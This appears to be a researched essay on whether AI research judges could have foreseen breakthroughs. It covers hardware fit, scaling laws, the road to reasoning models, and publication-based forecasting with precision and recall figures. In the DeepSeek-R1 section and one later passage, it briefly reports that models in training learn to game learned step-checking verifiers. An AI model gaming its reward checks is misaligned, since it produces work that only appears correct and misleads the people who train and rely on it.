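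Suppose a manufacturer announces a chip that multiplies tables of numbers at a quarter of the current cost and does everything else at the same cost. One method spends 90% of its computing budget on this multiplication, and another spends 30%. The first method's computing cost will fall by 67.5% and the second's by 22.5%. A research judge can work this out as soon as it sees the specifications, if someone has measured how each method divides its computing budget. The calculation doesn't show how much the first method's results will improve if the laboratory spends the savings on larger models, which a judge in 2011 needed to know about neural networks.

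Sometimes people can also predict what future chips will do from what a method needs. In 2020 Hooker thought it reasonable to predict that the next few generations of chips would support networks with many of their connections removed. Such networks need less arithmetic, but the chips of the time couldn't take full advantage of the missing connections. Researchers widely agreed that the technique worked, so chip designers could safely invest in it, and the first chips with some support for it were already on sale.

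Methods without customers are harder to judge. Capsule networks, a 2017 design, were meant to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other chips built around multiplying tables of numbers. If a roadmap shows more chips of this kind, a judge can predict that capsule networks will fall further behind in speed. But their poor record on those chips doesn't show whether they would do well on hardware that suited them, and Hooker concedes that such questions are difficult to answer without building the hardware.

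## Did unusual results announce scaling and reasoning models?

Chip makers publish roadmaps, but the only sign that a research field is about to change may be a few results that look out of line with the rest. Around 2020, AI laboratories began to get large gains from scaling, or training much bigger language models on more text with little change in design. From late 2024 they also got large gains from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In both cases researchers had published relevant results years earlier.

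### Scaling laws

At the Chinese internet company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They used larger and larger samples of data, each about twice the size of the one before, and about 50 years of GPU time in total. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

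error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that determines how steeply the error falls. Theory had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation β was about −0.128, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^−0.128, or about 0.74.

A scaling law is more useful to a forecaster than a single odd result. AlexNet's winning margin in 2012 gave nobody a way to calculate how well a network ten times its size would do. A law fitted to small, cheap training runs predicts the result of a large run before anyone pays for it, and the large run can then prove the prediction wrong. A lucky random seed or a badly tuned rival can produce one impressive score, but is unlikely to produce a straight line across runs of many sizes.

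Hestness and colleagues wrote that advances in model design often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended adding data and computing power as a less risky way to make progress. Forecasting progress from these additions also avoids MacIntyre's problem with the wheel, because the forecaster doesn't have to imagine the next invention.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to the size of language models and the computing used to train them. Most details of the design mattered little. A model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers when both had about the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers). The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the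 nat. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss is

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is the training computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. The last column of the table turns each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.

| Training computing (petaflop/s-days) | Forecast loss (nats) | Equally likely tokens |
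|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 3,640 | 1.76 | 5.8 |

The last row shows the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the model four months later. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and the paper reported that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with little or no departure. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen used the paper's curve to estimate GPT-3's loss at about 1.73, close to the 1.76 that the January formula gives. The January formula was therefore a good forecast, although the match is only approximate because the two formulas come from models trained on different text.

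Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their forecast should fail. Their formula relating loss to computing eventually predicts a lower loss than the amount of training text allows. They estimated that this contradiction would appear at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the law to break down there or earlier. In January they described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but by May GPT-3 had used more than a third of that much computing.

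### What the loss did not reveal

A lower loss has little value in itself, and the formula could not predict which abilities would come with it. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was weak at tasks it had no special training for. It got 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, and was more than 35 points behind the best systems on a test of conversation. GPT-3 got 30% on Natural Questions after seeing some examples in its prompt. On TriviaQA, another quiz, it beat specially trained models that, like GPT-3, had to answer from memory.

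Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide apparently sudden changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, since one cannot tell from the growth alone which technologies are behind it. The warning was sensible, but a laboratory could not have used it to choose a project.

Results from small models could also be misleading about large ones. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several worked examples. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%. Someone who had tried the format only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

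*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, written after GPT-3, projects larger models' scores on individual tests and notes that the scaling laws for loss don't directly give these scores. A forecaster needs a separate curve for each ability, and can draw one only for abilities that someone has thought to measure.

The formula also could not have shown that a model might do better with more computing while it answers, because its C counts only the computing used in training.

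Even the training advice from Kaplan and colleagues soon went out of date. They had recommended that a laboratory with ten times as much computing train a model about five times as large on only twice as much data. By May 2022, newer scaling laws, named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla, had changed this advice, although larger training runs still improved models. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen concluded from the new laws that the largest models had been trained on too little data for their size, and predicted that the growth in parameters would stop.

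### Forecasts and objections in 2020

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) appeared in April 2020, after the scaling laws and before GPT-3. It argued that models need to learn from perception, action and social contact as well as text, partly because the gains from scaling seemed to be shrinking. Doubling the size of the best models had recently raised accuracy on LAMBADA by only 1.5%. Brown and colleagues quote the paper's claim that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward".

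A month later, GPT-3 beat the previous best result on the same test by 8 percentage points, or by 18 with a fill-in-the-blank format. In a later version of their paper, the critics accept that more computing will bring further gains, but maintain that the gains are shrinking quickly and that GPT-3 still got 25% of the test wrong. It got only 14% wrong with the fill-in-the-blank format, so part of the apparent limit came from how researchers had posed the questions.

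Someone judging the evidence in April 2020 thus had two trends that pointed in different directions. The loss had followed a straight line over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute, while LAMBADA scores had flattened across three large models. The loss trend deserved more weight because it was longer, but LAMBADA was closer to something a user might want. Branwen, who became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, had made the same mistake as the critics and admitted to being surprised. Branwen had thought the curves were starting to bend and that models with more than 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

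Branwen's essay originated in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), from the month GPT-3 appeared. It therefore reacted to GPT-3 and forecast only what came next. Branwen knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that abilities like GPT-3's would appear in a model of that size.

Branwen expected models with trillions of parameters to be affordable and useful, and calculated that 1,000 times more computing would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24. The calculation extends the power law far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss had fallen by about a quarter, from about 2.30 to 1.73 nats. The essay gives the fall as half because it compares a figure in bits with one in nats. The forecast fall of 28% would have been about as large as the one that had just produced GPT-3's new abilities, which makes Branwen's case stronger than it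 looked.

In the essay, Branwen wrongly thought it unlikely that many other laboratories would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Anyone could detect the shift by August 2021. The size of the leading language models was then growing about tenfold a year, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), while hardware took four years to improve by the same factor.

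The essay also shows how hard it can be to fix a forecast origin. Branwen has kept editing it, so one passage describes GPT-3 as a quarter of a year old and another contains a note from 2025. Anyone who uses the essay to test foresight needs an archived copy from 2020.

### The precursors of reasoning models

There was no public curve to extrapolate for reasoning models. *STaR*, published in March 2022, describes a way for a language model to learn from its own reasoning. The model tries to solve problems step by step. When it gets one wrong, the researchers give it the right answer and have it write an explanation that leads to that answer. They then train the model on the explanations that end in correct answers, and repeat.

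The method fails if the starting model is too weak, as GPT-2 was even for arithmetic. It also works badly on yes-or-no questions, because lucky guesses let bad explanations into the training data. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 20 of 100 such questions and guesses on the other 80. About 40 guesses will be right, so two thirds of the explanations it learns from will be bad. If the answers are numbers that a guess would match only once in 100 tries, the model will learn from about one bad explanation alongside the 20 good ones. The researchers nonetheless called the approach very general and expected more sophisticated techniques to build on it.

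Two months later, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that letting models write out their steps and training them on their own output were producing large gains, and that more would surely follow. Branwen also suggested that automated theorem proving might be near a "phase transition". This comes close to a public forecast of reasoning models more than two years before the first one, though Branwen gave no probability.

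The next prominent result pointed to a different method. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues paid people to check every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, then used their judgments to train a verifier, a second model that judges whether each step is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that checking steps improved performance by about 8% compared with checking only final answers.

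The human labels were expensive, so other researchers looked for cheaper ones. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) replaced them with percentage scores that a model helped to produce. *AutoPSV* (2024) treated a sharp drop in a verifier's confidence between steps as a sign of an error. Someone who followed this work in mid-2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress would come from better checking of steps.

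On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. The model placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad and beat people with doctorates on a science test. OpenAI attributed these results to large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published its own method in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with the model DeepSeek-V3-Base and rewarded it almost entirely for correct final answers, which simple rules or test programs could check. They left out step-checking models because a model in training learns to exploit the weaknesses of the model judging it. In a later revision of the paper, accuracy on the same olympiad qualifier rises from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

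A judge that had bet on Lightman's result in 2023 would have been right that training models to reason would soon succeed, but might have spent the money on step labels that DeepSeek didn't need. Step checking may still prove useful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticises learned step-checkers because models can game them, and proposes checking steps with ordinary programs instead.

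### Why reinforcement learning began to pay

DeepSeek's training method helps to explain why the payoff rose when it did. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer gets a score of

(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

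If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem, it will get at least one right answer in 16 tries on only 1.6% of the problems. If its chance is 15.6%, the starting accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the olympiad qualifier, it will do so on 93% of them. The contrast would be less neat with real problems, which vary in difficulty, but the same training can be nearly useless for a weak model and very effective for a strong one.

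*STaR* had already described this limit for GPT-2. From it, a judge in 2022 could have predicted that once ordinary training produced models that sometimes solved hard problems with checkable answers, rewarding right answers would improve them further. The judge could then have tracked each new model's success rate on such problems. But the judge could not have known whether the gains would stop after a few training steps or continue through a run as long as DeepSeek's, which lasted 10,400 steps.

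The DeepSeek team also described where the method might work next. It had brought little improvement in software engineering because, they said, slow tests delayed training, and they expected later versions to fix this. They were less hopeful about writing and other tasks that can't be reliably checked. These forecasts are useful to a research judge because they identify obstacles whose removal the judge can watch for.

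### Evidence inside OpenAI

The best evidence that reasoning models would work was a new scaling law, and OpenAI had it before outsiders did. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, three members of the o1 team, including Hunter Lightman, discuss discovering before the release that results improved steadily with the computing used to answer. OpenAI published two graphs with o1, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes as showing that accuracy rose with more computing in training and with more computing for each answer. The rise was roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing.

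Someone at OpenAI who saw early versions of those lines could have extended them, much as readers of the January 2020 paper could extend the line for loss. Outsiders had the scaling laws four months before GPT-3, but they got the graphs for o1 on the same day as the model. Until then they had only partial evidence, such as *STaR*, the step-checking papers and an August 2024 paper from Google DeepMind and Berkeley that *o1* (2024) lists as a precursor. An outside forecaster who gave reasoning models a modest probability in mid-2024 may have used the public evidence well, even though an insider would have been right to give a much higher probability.

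The release showed outsiders that the approach worked but left much of the method secret. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, wondered how OpenAI selected the reasoning it used for training. Still, just knowing that something works can be valuable. Branwen's 2020 essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one atomic secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible, since scientists who know that a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it. DeepSeek published its method four months after o1, though it is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement helped. DeepSeek's model was also not a fully independent confirmation, because the web pages it was trained on included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

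Insiders also had more reason to make bold forecasts. On the day of the release, Noam Brown, another member of the o1 team, wrote that OpenAI wanted future versions to think for hours, days or weeks, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Striking results that led nowhere

Many results looked at least as promising as *STaR* but did not redirect the field, including capsule networks, the 2017 design for image recognition. In 2022 Branwen was watching simple networks called MLPs, which had suddenly become competitive with designs researchers had refined for years. Branwen later wrote that MLPs remained distinctly inferior and that nobody uses them in practice. Branwen had also once hoped computers could search automatically for better network designs, but by 2022 considered that work a waste compared with enlarging a standard model.

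Scaling laws gave researchers one way to judge such results. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not make it fall more steeply as data increased. If so, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the training data by a fixed amount. In machine translation, a design that cuts the error by 10% is equivalent to about 2.3 times as much data. A laboratory that expects to have 100 times as much data in a few years can then treat the new design as a modest gain.

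This would have been a good reason to doubt capsule networks and MLPs, but also to doubt the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with more computing power. A safer test is to train the new and old methods at several sizes and see whether the gap widens. Researchers could have run that test on MLPs at moderate cost, but the larger sizes would have been expensive for capsule networks, which ran slowly on the available chips.

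The test would have been less useful for *STaR* in 2022. The method failed with GPT-2 but worked with a larger model, which suggested that its benefit depended on the model's strength, but the strong models needed to settle this did not exist yet. A judge could have put *STaR* on a list of methods to retry with each new generation of models. But the list would have been long, and retesting everything on it would have used computing power that could have gone to scaling.

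Some research also ends for reasons largely unrelated to its payoff. Branwen expected much from a successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, play games and control a robot. According to a later note, Google stopped that research after the success of ChatGPT, when it merged its AI laboratories to build a competitor. A judge trained on the later record would count Gato as a false alarm, although nobody had found out whether a larger version would work.

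In the 2022 list, Branwen also forecast that at least one unexpected shift would probably come within two years. The precedent was the sudden success of diffusion models at generating images after June 2020. Branwen had not seen anyone explain, even in hindsight, why people should have expected it.

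## Does the publication record change before a field does?

*STaR* was one of many thousands of machine-learning papers that appeared in 2022, far more than anyone could read. A program can process them all, count topics, trace citations and compare wording from month to month. If researchers change what they write about before a new method pays off, the program could give a laboratory some lead time. If they change it only afterward, the program can help the laboratory detect the shift but not foresee it.

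### A standard borrowed from storm forecasts

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tested this idea from 2011 to 2017 in a programme called FUSE. The basic hypothesis, according to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, was that emerging technologies leave detectable traces in public papers and patents.

*A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by the programme's founding manager, describes why it was hard to decide what counts as a good forecast. Growth rates were erratic for small topics, since a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled. Information from later years also leaked into the forecasting systems' training data. After consulting likely users, the programme borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. Predictions of major storms three days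 ahead are right about one time in three, and forecasters miss about half of the storms that occur.

Their precision, the share of alarms that prove right, is thus about 33%, and their recall, the share of real events that they flagged, is about 50%. The critical success index combines the two:

index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Storm forecasters have two false alarms and one miss for every hit, so their index is 1/4, or 25%.

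Klavans and colleagues tried to forecast research growth with an index of at least 25%. They used citations to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters, and predicted which clusters would raise their share of all publications by more than 8% a year over three years. In computing, about 5% of the larger clusters grew that fast after 2014. The forecast flagged 64.5% of them, and 42.9% of the clusters it flagged did grow that fast, which gives an index of about 35%. The index passed 25% in six of nine broad fields. The researchers had fitted the forecast partly to the same year's results, but this probably raised the index only a little, because they fitted just four weights to some 160,000 cases.

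The forecast worked mainly because growing clusters tend to keep growing. About 18% of the clusters whose share was at its peak in the forecast year went on to exceptional growth, compared with fewer than 1% of those that had peaked three or more years earlier. This helps find topics that are already growing, but a forecaster who relies on momentum will do worst when a field changes direction. In 2018 the method's ten strongest forecasts for AI included convolutional networks, image captioning and word embedding, an older way of representing words as lists of numbers. The ten did not include the Transformer, which was then a year old, or large language models. Klavans and colleagues promised to score these forecasts with data up to 2021, but Gracia (2026, *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*) looked for the scores and did not find them.

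A model can be right most of the time and still miss most of the splits and mergers in a field. Liu, Saganowski and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Evolution of Physics Research*, trained models to predict whether a cluster of papers would continue, dissolve, merge with another or split in the following year. On one network of papers from 1981 to 2010, the best model was right 80.6% of the time, but it labelled 31 of 33 splits and 38 of 56 mergers as continuations. It did much better on splits when the researchers gave it equal numbers of each event, but real forecasters don't get such balanced data.

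Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains a similar map of research clusters. CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* warns that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions". The centre's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) nevertheless forecasts which clusters will grow extremely fast. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* describes training the model on 80% of the clusters and testing it on the other 20%, using forecast years from 2015 to 2022 for both. This checks whether the model works on clusters it wasn't trained on, but only in years that the training data covered, whereas a forecaster facing a break needs a model that works in years outside that data.

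Other researchers forecast new combinations of ideas. They build a network of concepts, linking two concepts when a paper uses both, and a program predicts which unlinked pairs researchers will combine next. Mario Krenn and colleagues have published open tests of this method for quantum physics and AI. The method can suggest a combination nobody has tried, but only of concepts already in the network. A program working in 2016 could have linked "attention" with "translation", but could not have predicted a link to "Transformer".

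AUGUR, a 2018 system that Gracia reviews, partly avoids this problem. It identifies groups of existing topics whose researchers are collaborating at an increasing pace, and forecasts that a new topic will emerge among them. It doesn't name the new topic, so its forecasts are compatible with MacIntyre's argument about the wheel. In tests on computer science topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011, its precision reached 86% and its recall 76% in the best early years, but both were lower later. However, a new topic needed only five publications to count, so most of the correct forecasts are little help in identifying which topics changed a field.

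### Four criteria for a coming surge

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for early signs of larger changes by counting topics in 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Several topics stayed small for years and then surged. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

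Khanbayov and Kurban flag a topic as likely to surge if it meets four criteria:

1. It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
2. Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest yearly intervals.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set these thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. A topic counted as having exploded if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as it had in 2022.

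| | Exploded by 2025 | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 223 topics, 30 exploded (13.5%). The alarms caught 19 of those 30, a recall of 63%, and 19 of the 71 alarms were correct, a precision of 27%. A topic with an alarm was therefore twice as likely to explode as the average topic, while a topic without one had a 7% chance. The critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, was 23% (19 of 82), just below the storm forecasters' 25%. Flagging all 223 topics would have scored 13.5%.

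Most of the false alarms were topics that grew fast until 2022 and then slowed. Papers on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, reached 2.5 times their 2022 number, and those on offline reinforcement learning reached 1.6 times. The misses included interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold. Both failed the first criterion because they had appeared before 2020.

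### What a tripled count means

A relative threshold still depends on the overall growth of the field, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that it avoids this. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, about 2.3 times as many. A topic that kept the same share of papers would have more than doubled its paper count, and one that tripled its count by 2025 increased its share by a factor of only about 1.3. That is close to the standard of Klavans and colleagues, since a share that grows 8% a year is 1.26 times as large after three years.

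Some of the named cases look different when measured by share of papers rather than by count. Offline reinforcement learning reached its highest count in 2025, after a 60% rise, but its share had fallen by almost a third. Interpretability nearly doubled its share. Language models surged by either measure, with their share growing almost fivefold.

The test also left out the most abrupt changes. A topic needed ten papers in 2022 to be among the 223, and several topics that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight in the 2025 data barely existed then. "Reasoning" did not appear as a topic in 2023, but had 47 papers in 2024 and 216 in 2025. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, went from one paper in 2023 to 97 in 2025. Neither could count as a miss, so the 63% recall applies only to topics that were already visible, and the recall for all surges must be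 lower.

Hindsight also influenced the criteria somewhat. Khanbayov and Kurban chose them after looking at five earlier surges, including language models, diffusion models and a way of representing three-dimensional scenes that took off in 2024. Parts of those surges fall within the test years, so even though the thresholds may come only from data up to 2021, the two researchers knew what had happened next when they chose what to measure.

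The criteria flag 126 topics in the 2025 data. Those that Khanbayov and Kurban expect to matter most in 2026–2028 include reasoning, AI agents, retrieval-augmented generation and world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. But in September 2024, more than a year before the last of the 2025 conferences, OpenAI had shown that training models to reason works. For reasoning, then, the list is a forecast of how many papers researchers will write about a shift that had already happened.

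Paper counts can miss an abrupt change when an old method becomes more useful. Khanbayov and Kurban use reinforcement learning as their example of smooth growth, from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, with some acceleration near the end. Yet its usefulness for language models changed sharply in late 2024. The first criterion would also have ruled out reinforcement learning because the topic was too old, just as it would have ruled out neural networks in the years before AlexNet.

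### Citations come too late

Citations can show whether researchers have stopped building on older work, which a count of topics can't. The best-known measure is the disruption index. For a new paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later papers cite the new paper but not its references. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 40 cite it with its references and 900 cite only the references, the index is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Without those 900 papers, it would be 0.2. A paper that builds on popular work can therefore score near zero even if most papers that cite it don't cite its references. Higgs's paper scored near the very bottom on this index.

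Researchers usually wait for five years of citations before calculating the index. The paper that introduced the Transformer appeared in the second quarter of 2017, so it could not have a five-year score until the second quarter of 2022. By then, Transformers made up almost half of the designs in language-processing papers.

Even after the wait, the index hardly showed the change. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, calculated two versions of the index for well-cited language-processing papers, one with R and one without, and took a third from an existing database. All three stayed near zero while Transformers replaced recurrent networks, the family of designs that includes the LSTM and reads text one word at a time. The paper that introduced attention, the mechanism Transformers rely on, scored 0.10, and BERT, one of the first widely used Transformers, scored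 −0.06. The Transformer paper itself has no usable score because the citation database has split its record into fragments.

Gracia averaged the index over the papers on each biomedical topic to test whether it could forecast which topics would grow. It did no better than picking topics at random from the same candidates, even when calculated with all the citations known today. Gracia suggests that a paper can consolidate earlier work and still belong to a topic that is about to grow rapidly. A measure of unusual combinations of sources, which needs no later citations, did no better.

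### Reading abstracts for what researchers assume

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues expected researchers to change their assumptions before they changed their citations. To test this, they gave a cheap language model the titles and abstracts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022, about 23,600 of which dealt with sequences such as sentences. They asked the model to identify each paper's type of design and to judge whether the paper's method assumed recurrence, whether the paper disputed the need for recurrence, and whether it reported limits of recurrent networks. They told the model to support these judgments with quotes from the abstract and not to use outside knowledge.

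From the answers, the researchers calculated four signals for each quarter:

- adoption, the share of papers that assume the ruling method
- contestation, the share that dispute it
- stress, the share that report its limits
- surprise, a measure of how far the mix of designs has moved since the previous quarter

They smoothed each signal over two quarters. A signal triggered an alarm when it stayed more than two standard deviations above its early average for two consecutive quarters. They fixed this rule before running the detection, then repeated the procedure on computer vision, where deep networks replaced hand-designed image features after AlexNet.

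| Signal | First alarm in language processing | First alarm in vision |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | First quarter of 2016 | None, because the share was falling |
| Contestation | None | First quarter of 2013 |
| Stress | None | Second quarter of 2014 |
| Surprise | None that could be trusted | First quarter of 2014 |

In language processing, the alarm came five quarters before the Transformer paper. The headline result is a lead of 25 quarters, but that is measured from when the paper's five-year citation index could first be calculated, so 20 of those quarters are the five years the index requires. Someone who read the paper on the day it appeared would also have been 20 quarters ahead of the index. In vision, the first alarm came one quarter after AlexNet's win. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues make this distinction themselves and call the vision result contemporaneous.

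The surprise measure failed in language processing partly because the change was slow. Surprise is the sum, over all designs, of P × ln(P/Q), where P is a design's share of papers this quarter and Q is its share in the previous quarter. Suppose a new design goes from 25% to 75% of papers in one quarter, and one old design accounts for all the other papers. The surprise is 0.55. If the same change takes ten quarters, at five percentage points each, the surprise is 0.005 to 0.007 per quarter, and the ten values total about a tenth of the surprise from the single jump. Random variation in a quarter with few papers can easily hide values that small.

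### An alarm for the rise or the fall?

The five-quarter lead depends on what the alarm of early 2016 meant. The alarm went off because recurrent networks had become about three times as common. Adoption, the share of papers that assumed recurrence, had risen from an average of about 0.20 in the early years to 0.62 in the first quarter of 2016. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues note that the share then collapsed, but nobody in early 2016 could have seen that.

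A laboratory that received this alarm at the time would probably have concluded that recurrent networks were winning and invested in them. Two of the other signals, contestation and stress, would have given it a reason to expect their decline, but neither reached the threshold. The alarm seems more likely to have detected the previous break, in which recurrent networks replaced older statistical methods. The researchers' own data support this reading, since many of the early papers that didn't use recurrence were published before neural networks dominated the field.

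The rule detects when adoption of a method is high, and adoption can stay high for years before it peaks or declines. So the alarm isn't a reliable warning, even if a method is most vulnerable at its peak. If the researchers had tracked the assumption that language models need Transformers, the same rule would presumably have set off an alarm within a few years of 2017, yet Transformers still dominate. To use adoption as a warning of decline, a forecaster would need to know how often methods that rise this fast are soon replaced, and two cases are too few to establish that.

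The researchers also knew in advance which assumption would fail. They partly addressed this by having a program group the assumptions it found in the abstracts, without telling it which one mattered. Reliance on recurrence was one of the 16 groups it produced, but only the eleventh largest. A forecaster in 2015 might therefore have had to watch all 16, and each would have been another source of false alarms.

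Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose both shifts for being well documented, so the study can't show how often the alarm goes off when no shift follows. One comparison group of language papers set off no alarm, but the comparison group in vision eventually did, because deep learning spread there too. The language model that read the abstracts was also trained on text written after the shifts. A check found no unsupported positive judgments among 38 in language processing or 41 in vision. Still, hindsight may lead the model to give more weight to a passing complaint about recurrence than a reader in 2015 would have. The researchers propose repeating the test with models trained only on earlier text, and adding statistical warning signs such as rising variance.

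### When the vocabulary changes

The study gives stronger evidence on the related question of whether a model trained on papers from one period can still classify papers from the next. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues trained a simple model on papers up to 2017 to tell from individual words whether a paper relied on recurrence or departed from it, then tested it on papers from 2019 onwards.

They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen paper of one kind above a randomly chosen paper of the other kind. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The keyword model's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. About 97% of its most useful words had changed, from words such as "convolutional", "gram" and "vector" before the shift to words such as "bert", "transformer" and "pretrained" afterwards.

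Adding new words to a keyword list as they appear would still miss many papers. The word "transformer" occurred in only about a quarter of the papers that had moved away from recurrence, and nobody could have listed it in 2015. A forecaster could, however, have asked in 2015 whether a method needed recurrence. Among papers that used the new vocabulary, where a keyword doesn't help, sorting by type of method matched human readers' judgments with an AUC of 0.79.

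A research judge that learned to recognise promising work by its wording may lose accuracy in the same way. It would do better to learn what a method assumes and requires, because a later reader can still check these in a design with an unfamiliar name. But the test covered recognising how a paper works, which is much easier than predicting whether the work will pay off.

### Finding the signs with hindsight

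The early signs of a change are hard to pick out even after learning which topic grew. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024. They searched the older literature for small research directions that had grown and were still heavily cited in 2024, and two experts confirmed 66 of them. They then gave seven AI systems each topic's name and asked them to identify the early directions that had led to it, using only evidence up to the end of 2023.

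The best system's ten most confident answers included 18.5% of the directions. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 10.1%. These scores are probably too low, because two reviewers judged 57% and 49% of a sample of "wrong" answers to be plausible early signs. But the systems had a large advantage over a real forecaster, who doesn't know which topics will succeed. Some had also learned from text written after 2023 and may not have followed the instruction to ignore it.

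### Forecasts sealed until 2029

Gracia's study is the most careful attempt so far to remove hindsight from such tests. It uses PubMed, a database of about 40 million biomedical records. A topic succeeds if its yearly number of papers triples and reaches at least 100 within three years, and fails if the number drops by 30%. Only 1.4% of topics succeed. Each method chose 20 topics for each year from 2017 to 2022, or 120 per method.

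| How the 120 topics were chosen | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection, which looks for sudden rises in activity | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the new detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The new detector | 85 | 3 |

Choosing the fastest-growing topics found 12 times as many successes as chance, but also more than four times as many failures. Burst detection did much better, although it responds to a surge that has already begun. The new detector's result looks excellent, but Gracia developed it over months while knowing which topics had succeeded. Gracia also has a financial interest in the company that sells the detector's lists, and the company keeps the design secret, so nobody else can rebuild it. Gracia reports that one revision accidentally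 used data from after the forecast dates and performed far worse without them.

Gracia has therefore published digital fingerprints of six new lists, so that any later change to the lists can be detected. Two use exactly the detector in the table, and Gracia will judge one in early 2029 and the other in early 2030. Gracia has promised to call the original result an artefact if the lists do no better than chance.

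The study also shows that an early sign can be of little use. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded 56 of the detector's 63 successful topics before the detector listed them, typically by almost five years. But NIH funds so much research that its grants barely help identify which topics will succeed. Among the detector's candidates, 20.8% of those with NIH funding succeeded, compared with 20.2% of all candidates.

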